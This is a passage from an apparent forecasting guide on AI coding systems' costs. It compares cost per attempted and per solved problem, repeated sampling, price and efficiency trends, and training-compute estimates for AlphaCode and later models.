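The cost of computing per attempted problem can rise while the cost per solved problem falls. Suppose that this year's system uses \$2 of computing on each problem and solves 40% of them. Each solved problem then costs \$5, because the developer also pays for the failures. If next year's system uses \$3 per problem and solves 75%, each solved problem costs \$4. In this example, Gidney's 70% prediction would be wrong if "per problem" means per problem attempted, but right if it means per problem solved.

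If $C$ is the total inference compute, $N$ the number of problems and $s$ the success rate, the two measures are $C/N$ and $C/(Ns)$. A third measure is the extra compute needed to solve one more problem:

$$\frac{C_2 - C_1}{N\,(s_2 - s_1)}$$

On 100 problems, next year's system costs \$100 more to run and solves 35 more, so each additional solved problem costs about \$2.86. That is cheap because the system has improved. When a developer only runs the same system for longer, each additional solved problem usually costs far more than the average solved problem.

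Compute per solved problem falls only if the success rate grows by a larger factor than compute per attempted problem. If a model solves 40% of problems, a successor that solves all of them could use up to 2.5 times as much compute on each problem before compute per solved problem rose. Claude Opus 5 scores 96% on SWE-bench Verified, so a perfect successor could use only about 4% more. Measuring compute per solved problem rather than per attempted problem therefore makes little difference on a nearly saturated benchmark, but on a hard one it can determine whether compute appears to rise or fall.

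### How repeated sampling raises the success rate

The simplest way to spend more on a problem is to generate more programs. If each program has a chance $p$ of being correct, independently of the others, then all $k$ of them fail with chance $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of solving the problem is 10% with 10 programs, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. A 50-fold increase in the number of programs can therefore take a single problem from probably unsolved to almost certainly solved.

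A benchmark contains problems of mixed difficulty, which makes the average rise much more slowly. Suppose a benchmark has five equal groups of problems, with $p$ at one in ten, one in a hundred and so on down to one in 100,000. Ten programs per problem solve 15% of the benchmark, a hundred solve 35%, a thousand 55% and ten thousand 75%. Each tenfold increase adds about 20 points because it brings one more group within reach. More generally, if the problems are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $p = 1$ down to some smallest value $p_{\min}$, then

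$$\text{share solved} \approx \frac{\ln k + 0.58}{\ln(1/p_{\min})}$$

as long as $k$ is well below $1/p_{\min}$. The share solved rises in a straight line with the logarithm of $k$, so steady gains require exponentially growing costs. The straight line comes from the spread of difficulty, and a real benchmark may have a gap in it. If the remaining problems are ones the model can never solve, more sampling adds nothing.

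Davis's figure of $10^{60}$ samples for a 200-line program comes from the same arithmetic. Each 20-line piece takes a million tries, and all ten pieces have to be right in the same sample. If something can check each piece before the system goes on to the next, the program takes only about ten million tries. Davis's calculation has been a poor guide to later coding agents because they can run their code and revise it.

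### What ten more points would have cost AlphaCode

Li and colleagues found that AlphaCode's success rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs it generated, though the 10@k curve flattened slightly at the high end. The table gives validation-set results for the 41-billion-parameter model with clustering. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Programs per problem | Success rate (10@k) | Programs per solved problem | Extra programs per additional solved problem |
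|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | 4,800 | – |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 38,000 | 173,000 |
| 100,000 | 31.8% | 314,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% | 2.9 million | 37.5 million |

In the last step, an additional solved problem took about thirteen times as many programs as the average solved problem.

The success rate rose by an average of 4.4 points per tenfold increase in programs. At that pace, another 10 points would have taken about 190 times as many programs, or 190 million per problem. At the pace of the last step, 2.4 points, it would have taken 15 billion per problem. The slowdown may be partly luck, since 2.4 points is only about three of the 117 problems. But the gains also shrank on the test set, from 9.0 points for the first tenfold increase to 4.2 for the second. Even at the average pace, each additional solved problem would have taken almost two billion extra programs.

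The alternative is to use a better model. Li and colleagues found that the solve rates of larger models rose faster as they generated more programs. Without clustering, the versions of AlphaCode with 9 billion and 41 billion parameters both solved 16.9% of problems with a thousand programs per problem, but with a million the larger one solved 31.8% and the smaller one 30.1%. By interpolation, the larger model needed about 340,000 programs to reach 30.1%, but each program took more compute. If compute per program is proportional to the number of parameters, the larger model used about 1.6 times as much compute for the same score. Li and colleagues report that larger models eventually score higher at equal sampling compute, but a forecaster can't assume that fewer samples mean less compute. The same caution applies to AlphaCode 2, the 2023 successor, because its developers reported its efficiency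 in samples.

Gidney's second prediction needs a baseline in FLOP. A common approximation is two operations per parameter per token processed. AlphaCode's input was limited to 1,536 tokens and its output to 768, and most of its parameters were in the decoder, which generates the output. Generating one program therefore took at most about $7 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP. The test-set run generated 100,000 programs per problem and solved 29.6% of problems, so it used roughly $7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per attempted problem and $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ per solved problem, not counting the clustering.

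DeepMind simulated each of the ten contests using 7,500 of Google's TPU chips for two hours, or 150,000 chip-hours in total. AlphaCode solved 15 problems in the first of three evaluations, an average of 10,000 chip-hours per solved problem.

### Why sampling needs a reliable checker

Repeated sampling worked far better on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of software repairs. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample each and 56% with 250. That is a gain of about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in samples, almost four times AlphaCode's. The best single-sample result from any system at the time was 43%.

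The issues varied in difficulty. If each sample had a 15.9% chance of solving any given issue, ten samples per issue would already have solved 82% of them. The number of samples per solved issue rose from about 6 to about 450.

Brown and colleagues found that the share solved often follows a straight line in the logarithm of $k$, and that an exponentiated power law can also describe it. One such law is

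$$\text{share solved} = e^{-a k^{-b}}.$$

A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite results has $a = 1.84$ and $b = 0.21$. It predicts a success rate of 65% with 1,000 samples, while the straight line predicts 66%. With 107,000 samples, the straight line predicts 100% and the power law only 85%. Two points aren't enough to show which is right, but forecasts that extend the sampling more than about tenfold should allow for the difference.

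The 56% also depends on a perfect checker, the benchmark's hidden tests, which a developer facing a new bug doesn't have. Brown and colleagues say the gains carry over directly in fields such as coding and formal proofs, where software can verify an answer. This is convincing for formal proofs, because a program can check every step, but code can be verified only as far as the available tests cover what it should do.

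Suppose a checker accepts every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones. An accepted program is then correct about 95% of the time if 16% of the samples are correct, but only about 9% of the time if 0.1% are. Drawing more samples produces more accepted programs but doesn't change the share that are correct. The success rate of a system that submits one accepted program at random will therefore level off on hard problems, even while pass@k keeps rising.

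When AlphaCode's largest model generated a million programs per problem, at least one passed the example tests on 92% of the validation problems, but the model solved only about a third of them. When Li and colleagues picked ten programs at random, without first filtering them by the example tests, generating more programs didn't help. In one simulated contest with unlimited submissions, AlphaCode made 345 wrong submissions before solving a problem with the lowest difficulty rating.

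### Building a forecast from tokens and prices

For a current model, a forecaster can usually split the cost into four factors:

$$\text{cost per solved problem} = \frac{\text{tokens per attempt} \times \text{attempts} \times \text{price per token}}{\text{success rate}}$$

An attempt here is one complete run at a problem, and the success rate is the share of problems solved after all the attempts. The forecast takes four steps:

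1. Take this year's value of every factor from the same run.
2. Predict next year's value of each factor from its own trend.
3. Multiply and divide as in the formula.
4. Combine the uncertainties on a logarithmic scale, because errors in a product multiply.

The system that solved 40% at \$2 per problem might make one attempt at each problem, using a million tokens at \$2 per million. If next year's system uses twice as many tokens at a price 25% lower, it spends \$3 per problem. If it solves 75% of the problems, it spends \$4 per solved problem.

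Suppose the forecaster's 80% ranges are 1 to 4 million tokens per attempted problem, \$1 to \$2.25 per million tokens and a success rate of 60% to 85%. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, the 80% range for the cost per solved problem is \$1.80 to \$9.10. There is about a 64% chance that this cost falls below this year's \$5, but a 26% chance that the cost per attempted problem falls below \$2. Both figures come from the same forecast, so if a question doesn't define "per problem", the right answer could be either 64% or 26%.

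The errors probably aren't independent. Longer reasoning raises both the number of tokens and the success rate, and a larger model may need fewer tokens but cost more per token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost fell only about threefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much. A forecaster who predicted the token count correctly but assumed a constant price per token would have expected the cost to fall almost ninefold too.

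### A cheaper fixed score and a more expensive record

The most direct evidence on cost trends comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They took the number of tokens that models had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs and multiplied it by the lowest prices on archived pages of Artificial Analysis, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

$$\ln(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t,$$

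where $t$ is time in years. The coefficient $\beta_2$ shows how fast the cost of a given score changes. The main results exclude any model for which an earlier one had both a better score and a lower cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | 90% interval | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest maths) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
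| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.68 to 32 | 13 |

The result for programming is by far the weakest. A factor below 1 means the cost rose, so the data are compatible with no progress, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. An agent working on SWE-bench also processes many cached tokens, stored text that the provider charges less to reread. These made up a significant part of the cost, but Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for them and used current ones.

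The sample excludes any new model that an earlier one beats on both score and cost, which also affects the rate. The estimates therefore apply to customers who always choose the best offer. With all 21 SWE-bench observations included, the yearly fall is only 1.6-fold, with an interval from 0.37 to 6.9.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can be true because setting each new record takes more tokens or more expensive ones, while matching an older score becomes cheap. Some SWE-bench Verified runs cost thousands of dollars, though the average cost of a run stayed roughly constant.

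The right trend to use depends on the question. If any system that beats last year's score counts, the relevant cost is that of the cheapest such system, which has probably fallen. Taken at face value, the SWE-bench estimate and its interval imply about a 90% chance that the cost of a fixed score is falling. If the question is about the record-holder, the cost per attempted problem is more likely to rise, and a higher success rate offsets little of that. For example, if the cost per attempted problem triples while the success rate goes from 60% to 80%, the cost per solved problem still rises 2.25-fold. Neither trend exactly fits the rewritten version of Gidney's prediction, which uses the first DeepMind system to beat AlphaCode, because that system may be neither the cheapest nor the best.

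### Price per token and price per completed task

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline across the whole market. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate a hedonic index, which tracks the price of a product of constant quality even as better products replace older ones. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%.

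Individual models' prices hardly changed. An index that compares each model only with itself fell by 0.07 log points a year, while the average posted price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by 0.07. The whole decline in quality-adjusted prices therefore came from customers getting better models for similar prices.

A forecaster who multiplies by the quality-adjusted price decline in the four-factor formula and then divides by a higher success rate counts the improvement twice. The formula uses the per-token price of next year's model, and in Zhu's data new models have tended to enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass. The quality-adjusted index is suited to forecasting what today's level of capability will cost.

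Contamination can also distort the index. Zhu found signs consistent with it in six benchmarks central to the capability scale. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the yearly logarithmic decline by 0.40 to 0.51 under two of the three ways of handling measurement error. This is possible because the price per unit of capability depends on the distances between models on the scale, which can shrink without changing the models' order.

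Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted decline in price per completed task, as all twelve intervals included zero. He multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, but Artificial Analysis had measured those token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to all earlier months. Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteen-fold a year since 2023, but Zhu's data included only 14 of the 87 models that had offered the lowest cost for their level in their dataset. Zhu acknowledges that his data can't test their estimate, so there may still have been a large decline among the cheapest models.

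Gundlach and colleagues disagree with Zhu partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues track the best deals and count all the tokens a benchmark run uses, while Zhu's main index covers the whole range of models and measures the price per token. A forecast for a company that switches to the cheapest adequate model every month should be closer to the faster rate.

### Why money and FLOP move apart

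Gidney's prediction is about computation, but most of this evidence is in dollars. A price cut can come from cheaper chips or a smaller profit margin, neither of which reduces the number of operations. A forecast of FLOP therefore uses operations per token instead of price per token.

Gundlach and colleagues try to separate these causes. They assume that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year. They also analyse open-weight models separately, because any company may download and run them, so competition should keep margins low. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a fixed score fell 4.6-fold a year for open-weight models. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, a 3.2-fold yearly fall remains (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), which they interpret as algorithmic progress. On the maths benchmark, the cost fell 11.7-fold for all models but only 4.7-fold for open-weight ones, which suggests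 that competition mattered more there.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the factor of 3.2 half the weight in a pooled estimate of efficiency progress, with three other estimates sharing the rest. But the factor depends heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues include every open-weight model on GPQA Diamond, instead of only those that perform well for their price, it falls to 0.85, which would mean that a given score took slightly more computation each year. The threefold gain is a reasonable starting point for forecasts about the most efficient models, but too optimistic for an arbitrary new model.

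Even chip time and FLOP can change by different factors. Li and colleagues compared a 1.15-billion-parameter AlphaCode model with a version of about the same size that used standard attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the others. AlphaCode's attention variant stored less data for each token, and the model wrote 4.74 programs per second on a TPU chip instead of 0.37. The success rates with 10,000 programs per problem were nearly the same, at 17.3% and 17.0%. A thirteenfold gain in speed would cut chip-hours per solved problem by about the same factor but would hardly change the FLOP count, because the chips had mainly been waiting for data from memory.

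Prices can rise even as computation becomes more efficient. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage of computing capacity is likely to raise the price of access to the best models, especially for agents that process a lot of text, while ordinary users move to smaller models. However, actual prices may have fallen faster than Zhu's list prices, which leave out discounts for large customers. A forecasting question in dollars should therefore specify the list price on a given day, and one in FLOP needs the model's size or a published FLOP count.

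### How long the cost of longer reasoning lasts

Epoch AI wrote its essay on FrontierMath costs in reply to Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher. Ord argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes, mainly helps models make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over many customers, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use.

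Ord's main evidence is a chart that OpenAI published for its o1 model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on AIME, a maths competition, from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. The chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axes, so Epoch AI doubts that it supports precise conclusions.

If compute rises 100-fold and the success rate rises fourfold, each solved problem takes 25 times as much compute. Epoch AI accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first but estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. The cost falls as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and run them on cheaper hardware. In Epoch AI's example, which uses the faster rate, a task that costs \$50,000 when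 an AI system first manages it would cost \$5,000 a year later and \$500 after two years.

At those rates, a 25-fold increase would take 1.4 to 2 years to disappear. After one year, a solved problem would still cost 2.5 to 5 times as much as before the longer reasoning. Epoch AI can therefore be right that the burden is temporary, but Ord's concern still matters more for a forecast of next year.

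The 5- to 10-fold rate may also overstate the decline outside benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate large ones do disproportionately well on tests and seem more brittle in general use. It also thinks there is probably a minimum size for a capable agent, which would eventually slow the decline.

Progress on programming benchmarks may depend less on extra spending than progress in some other subjects. Gundlach and colleagues compared the yearly gain in score with and without adjusting for the cost of the run. On GPQA Diamond, the adjustment cut the gain from 1.30 to 0.68 logits a year, so about half of the gain accompanied higher spending. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut the gain only from 1.10 to 0.89. The SWE-bench estimates rest on 13 observations and have standard errors of 0.57 and 0.33, so they are too uncertain to establish that programming differs.

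Spending can also rise because a system is attempting harder problems. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes spending more on the same task from taking on larger tasks, and argues that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable increases in inference. Suppose last year's system spent \$2 on each of 100 problems and solved the 40 easiest. This year's system spends \$1 on each of those 40 and solves them all, then spends \$6 on each of the other 60 and solves half. The average cost per solved problem, including failed attempts, rises from \$5 to \$5.71, even though the new system spends half as much on the problems the old one could solve. A forecaster can account for this by also comparing the systems' costs on the problems both solved.

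### How earlier cost trends have held up

Several price estimates from 2024 and early 2025 would have suggested a fall of about tenfold a year. Zhu cites Appenzeller's 2024 figure of roughly tenfold for models of equivalent performance, and estimates by Cottier and colleagues (2025) of 9- to 900-fold, depending on performance level. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI later warned that its earlier price data didn't account for reasoning models, which produce many more tokens.

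The results of Gundlach and colleagues, which cover some of the same period as these estimates but extend to November 2025, allow a rough check. A predicted tenfold yearly fall would have been close for contest maths and about twice the actual fall for GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. Extending the 900-fold rate would have been wrong by a factor of around a hundred. Prices tend to fall fastest at the highest levels of performance, where they start high and there is less history. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest range of scores and only a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest.

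The decline then seems to have paused, at least in price per token. From January to July 2026, the logarithm of Zhu's index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.28. Six months isn't long enough to show that the trend has ended, because prices at constant capability tend to fall in jumps when new models arrive. February and September 2025 accounted for half of the change in the index since the start of 2025. A one-year forecast should therefore have a wide range, as the result can depend on whether a single cheap model is released shortly before or after the deadline.

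Whoever writes the question should save the success rate, token counts, number of attempts and prices on the day it opens, so that both the cost per attempted problem and the cost per solved problem can be computed a year later. These figures may be hard to recover later. In 2026 Artificial Analysis listed prices and token counts per task on its current pages, which is enough to estimate the cost of a run, but Zhu could recover only the prices for earlier months. Gundlach and colleagues complain that private evaluators often keep benchmark costs and price histories to themselves.

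## Forecasting training cost

A forecast of "less training cost" can refer to the next record-setting system or to the cheapest system that reaches last year's score. Record-setting systems have tended to cost more each year, while matching an old record has tended to get cheaper. Suppose this year's best system cost \$10 million to train and solves 60% of a benchmark. Next year a large company spends \$24 million and reaches 75%, while a small team reaches 62% for \$3 million. The small team has beaten the old score for less money, but the new record cost more than the old one. Gidney's 55% prediction could refer to either. In the rewritten version, which is about the first DeepMind system to beat AlphaCode, the answer depends on whether DeepMind uses its better methods to raise the score or to reduce the training cost.

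### From parameters to dollars

A forecaster can estimate the cost of a single training run in three steps:

1. Multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. The result is the training compute in FLOP.
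2. Divide by the speed the chips really achieve, which is their peak speed times the utilisation, the share of that peak that the training run manages to use.
3. Convert the result from seconds to hours and multiply by the hourly price of a chip.

For $N$ parameters, $D$ tokens, a peak speed of $s$ FLOP per second, utilisation $u$ and an hourly price $r$, this gives

$$\text{cost} = \frac{6ND}{3600\,u\,s}\; r.$$

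Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens takes about $10^{24}$ FLOP. On chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, that requires about 694,000 chip-hours, or six days on 5,000 chips. At \$2 per chip-hour, the training run costs about \$1.4 million. If better methods triple efficiency within a year, training a model with the same capability costs about \$0.46 million. If computation also gets 30% cheaper, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed in their study of inference prices, the cost falls to \$0.32 million.

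Outsiders have to guess utilisation more often than any other input. If it is 30% instead of 40%, the first run costs \$1.9 million. Some models use only part of the network for each token, so counting all their parameters overstates the cost. For these models, the formula should include only the active parameters.

Papers often don't report training compute in a usable form, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models. Our World in Data describes two ways to estimate it. One is to count operations from the model's design and data, as above. The other is to multiply the number of chips by their running time and effective speed. Epoch AI's database counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, while some papers count the pair as one, so a careless comparison can be off by a factor of two. The database also doesn't adjust for the precision of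 the numbers, so a developer who switches to less precise arithmetic may save money without changing the FLOP count.

*Piccolo* (2026) illustrates the hardware method, although it describes a family of decision models rather than programming models. The project's main campaign used about 6,300 chip-hours, which comes to $2.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP at a reference speed of 123 trillion FLOP per second. The paper calls this "peak-equivalent" compute because the calculation assumes that the chips ran at full speed. At 40% utilisation, they would have carried out only $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. A forecaster who compares a peak-equivalent figure for one system with counted operations for another could therefore infer a 2.5-fold change even if both systems used the same amount of compute.

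### What the sum leaves out

The formula covers one successful run, but developers also pay for failed runs and for experiments with data and settings. *A Full Accounting of Models’ GPU Use* reports on a study by Jacob Morrison, Noah Smith and others, who added up the resources used to develop and train a family of open-weight models. Development took 82% of the chip-hours. If the same share applied to the example, the final run's \$1.4 million would be 18% of a \$7.7 million total.

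*Piccolo*'s 6,300 chip-hours include exploration, since they cover 647 training attempts, at an average of fewer than ten chip-hours each. They exclude later training of smaller models, evaluation, synthetic data production and the search for candidate models. They must also exclude the original training of the 27-billion-parameter model, because by the formula even the peak-equivalent total would cover only about 17 billion tokens, far too few to train a model of that size from scratch.

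Reinforcement learning needs a separate estimate because the model generates practice attempts before learning from them. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes about six. If the model learns from every attempt, the 6 in the formula becomes 8. If the developer discards three quarters of the attempts, each token the model learns from takes about 14 operations per parameter. Chips also tend to sit idle waiting for data during generation, so the dollar cost rises by more than the operation count.

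The estimate also omits staff costs. Ten engineers, each paid \$300,000 a year, cost \$1.5 million over six months, more than the computation in the example. Including staff greatly raises the estimated cost of small projects but hardly changes that of a run that uses hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

The base model is usually the most important omission from training cost estimates in programming, because so much of a model's ability comes from training on general code. Li and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode with 100,000 programs per problem. It solved 21.5% of the validation problems when trained first on GitHub code and then on contest problems, but only 10.5% when trained on contest problems alone. An estimate that counted only the contest training would leave out the stage responsible for about half of the score.

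### AlphaCode's training bill

DeepMind published enough detail for outsiders to estimate AlphaCode's training compute, but the answer depends on how they do it. The largest model had 41.1 billion parameters and processed 967 billion tokens. The simple formula gives $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or about 2,800 petaFLOP/s-days. (One petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP.)

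The formula's estimate is too high because it assumes that every token passes through every parameter. AlphaCode's decoder contained almost 90% of the parameters but handled only 768 of the 2,304 tokens in each training example. Using the network's published dimensions to count the decoder separately from the encoder, which read the problem, gives about $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or roughly 1,000 petaFLOP/s-days.

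Li and colleagues give only an order of magnitude, writing that training and sampling both required "hundreds of petaFLOPS days". After the work appeared in *Science* in December 2022, ETCentric's *Deepmind's AlphaCode AI Can Program Like Human Coders* (2022) repeated a figure of "over 2,000 petaflops" from the news site Ars Technica. A petaflop is a unit of speed here, not of total work, so this presumably means petaFLOP/s-days. The figure would fit the simple formula, but it would also fit the lower count of 1,000 if DeepMind measured chip time at peak speed and utilisation was around 50%. The news report doesn't give enough detail to tell which explanation is correct.

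The difference matters for Gidney's third prediction, because a successor trained with $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would have used less compute than AlphaCode by the simple formula and more by the detailed count. Whoever resolves the prediction has to apply the same method to both systems. The detailed count also seems to leave out fine-tuning, because the number of steps listed for the 1-billion-parameter version matches the first training stage alone.

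ETCentric also reports that the training used about 16 times as much electricity as an American household uses in a year. At roughly 10.7 megawatt-hours per household, that is about 170 megawatt-hours, or \$17,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. With the chips and price from the earlier example, $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP would cost about \$125,000. DeepMind's chips were older and slower, so the real cost was probably higher. Electricity was a small part of that cost, so a forecast of energy use is a poor substitute for a forecast of cost.

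In 2022, DeepMind was close to matching its 41-billion-parameter model with a cheaper one. It had stopped training the larger model early because of limited resources, and Li and colleagues considered that model undertrained compared with the smaller versions. The 9-billion-parameter version took slightly more than a quarter of the compute to train. With 100,000 programs per problem and no clustering, it solved 25.8% of the test problems, compared with 27.7% for the larger model. A modest improvement in method could have made up that difference. The main doubt about Gidney's third prediction was therefore whether DeepMind would want to train a cheaper model, since it could also use any improvement to get a higher score from a bigger one.

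### Coding agents built on somebody else's model

Many teams that publish the training cost of a coding agent start from a free base model and count only the cost of their own work. One example is DeepSWE (unrelated to the later benchmark of the same name), which the Agentica project and the cloud company Together AI released in July 2025. The team trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning for six days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips. The resulting agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per problem.

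Six days on 64 chips is about 9,200 chip-hours, which costs about \$18,000 at \$2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the cost of training the base model. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which takes about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model with 32 billion parameters, or nearly \$10 million at the example's rates. Including the base model makes the total cost more than 500 times as large.

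Including the base model's training can turn an apparent fall in training compute into a rise. At 40% utilisation, DeepSWE's own training used about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a seventh of AlphaCode's. With the base model included, it used almost 80 times as much as AlphaCode. The two systems took different tests, so neither ratio measures how efficiency changed at a fixed score.

When estimating what it costs to build a coding agent today, it is reasonable to count only the additional training and leave out the base model. Alibaba had already paid for the base model, anyone may use it, and dividing its cost among thousands of projects would add very little to each. But measuring whether AI methods are getting more efficient requires counting the base model in full, as the rewritten version of Gidney's prediction does.

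Frontier developers do not publish the training compute of their 2026 models, so a question about the record-holder's training cost needs an outside estimate. The question can name Epoch AI as the source and require a minimum confidence level, since Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence. It can also fix the day on which the resolver reads the figure, because estimates change when new information comes out. If no estimate meets the standard, the question should be void. Forecasters who have a choice will get a much firmer answer from a question about open-weight models.

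### How fast the cost of a fixed score falls

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers express its growth as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Published estimates differ widely. The table applies them to the \$1.4 million training run, with chip prices held constant.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in training compute | Cost of the same capability a year later |
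|---|---|---|
| First-stage training of language models, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | \$460,000 |
| Models that set capability records | about 6-fold (1 to 50) | \$230,000 |
| Models with the best methods for their time | about 9-fold (3 to 40) | \$150,000 |
| Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025, median | 16-fold | \$87,000 |
| The same, weighted mean | about 60-fold | \$23,000 |

The lowest figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out the gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which have been especially important for programming.

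Ho and a different group of colleagues later estimated the 6-fold and 9-fold rates on the capability scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They started from the straight-line relationship that Ruan and colleagues had also used for models trained with the same recipe:

$$C = k \ln F + b,$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the gain from more compute and $b$ reflects the quality of the methods. They then held $k$ fixed and measured how much $b$ rose each year among record-setting models. With an average $k$ of 0.168 and a yearly rise in $b$ of 0.297, the compute for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6.

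The uncertainty comes mostly from $k$, which is estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models. The first two families imply a 5-fold and a 4-fold yearly fall, while Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold one. If more compute improves the models within a family only a little, more of the progress over time must come from better methods. Ho and his colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The method also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models, which they had too little data to check.

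These constants give a rough forecast for a benchmark. In the earlier case, the best system scores 35% and the benchmark has a slope of 3. A developer who uses the same training compute next year gains 0.297 units of capability from better methods, which raises the score to about 57%. Halving the compute loses 0.116 units but still raises the score to 48%. Cutting it to a sixth would cancel the whole gain and leave the score at 35%. These figures assume the central estimate is right. At the bottom of the range, methods don't improve, so any cut in compute lowers the score.

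Unlike the other estimates, the highest ones measure how fast the training compute needed to catch up with earlier models falls. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, published them in December 2025. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, he looked for the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast that minimum fell. Developers who are catching up know that a capability is achievable, and they can train on text written by a larger model without counting the compute used to train that model. They can also let a model reason for longer, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

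His results range from about 2-fold a year to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the capability level. The estimates for some levels rest on only two or three record-holders, so a single unusual model can change the slope. Critics in the discussion added that some of the newer models' scores may come from contamination or from training aimed at the benchmarks. He was cautious about the estimates himself, and expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

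One critic replied with a testable forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had used an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a score of about 65 in September 2025. He predicted that a year later, the model that reached that level with the least compute would have used around $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, with an 80% interval from $6 \times 10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$. The researcher also thought this 13-fold fall quite likely. They disagreed more about how much of such a fall to call algorithmic progress than about what the data would show. The forecast assumes that the index keeps the same scale for a year.

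The catching-up rates are the right kind of evidence for forecasting the cheapest system that beats last year's score. A median of around 10-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 100-fold, seems sensible. This judgement leans towards the lower estimates because a single programming benchmark will have fewer competitors than a general index. The 3-fold to 6-fold rates fit better for the same developer's next model.

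Progress can also be much faster on one benchmark than on a general scale. In Li and colleagues' experiments with the 1-billion-parameter AlphaCode, changes to the fine-tuning alone raised the share of problems solved from 15.2% to 21.5%, with 100,000 programs per problem and no clustering. The 9-billion-parameter version used about 16 times the training compute and scored 5.6 points higher. If extra compute helps smaller models at the same rate, the fine-tuning changes raised the score as much as a more than 20-fold increase in compute would have. Such gains come early, before anyone has adapted the methods to the benchmark, and are harder to repeat on the next model.

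### What forecasters expected the largest runs to cost

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If this continues, the highest training cost would rise from \$100 million to \$240 million in a year. Costs can grow while methods improve because developers use the savings to train more capable models. With a 2.4-fold larger budget and a 3-fold gain in efficiency, a developer gets the equivalent of about seven times as much training, not counting any fall in chip prices.

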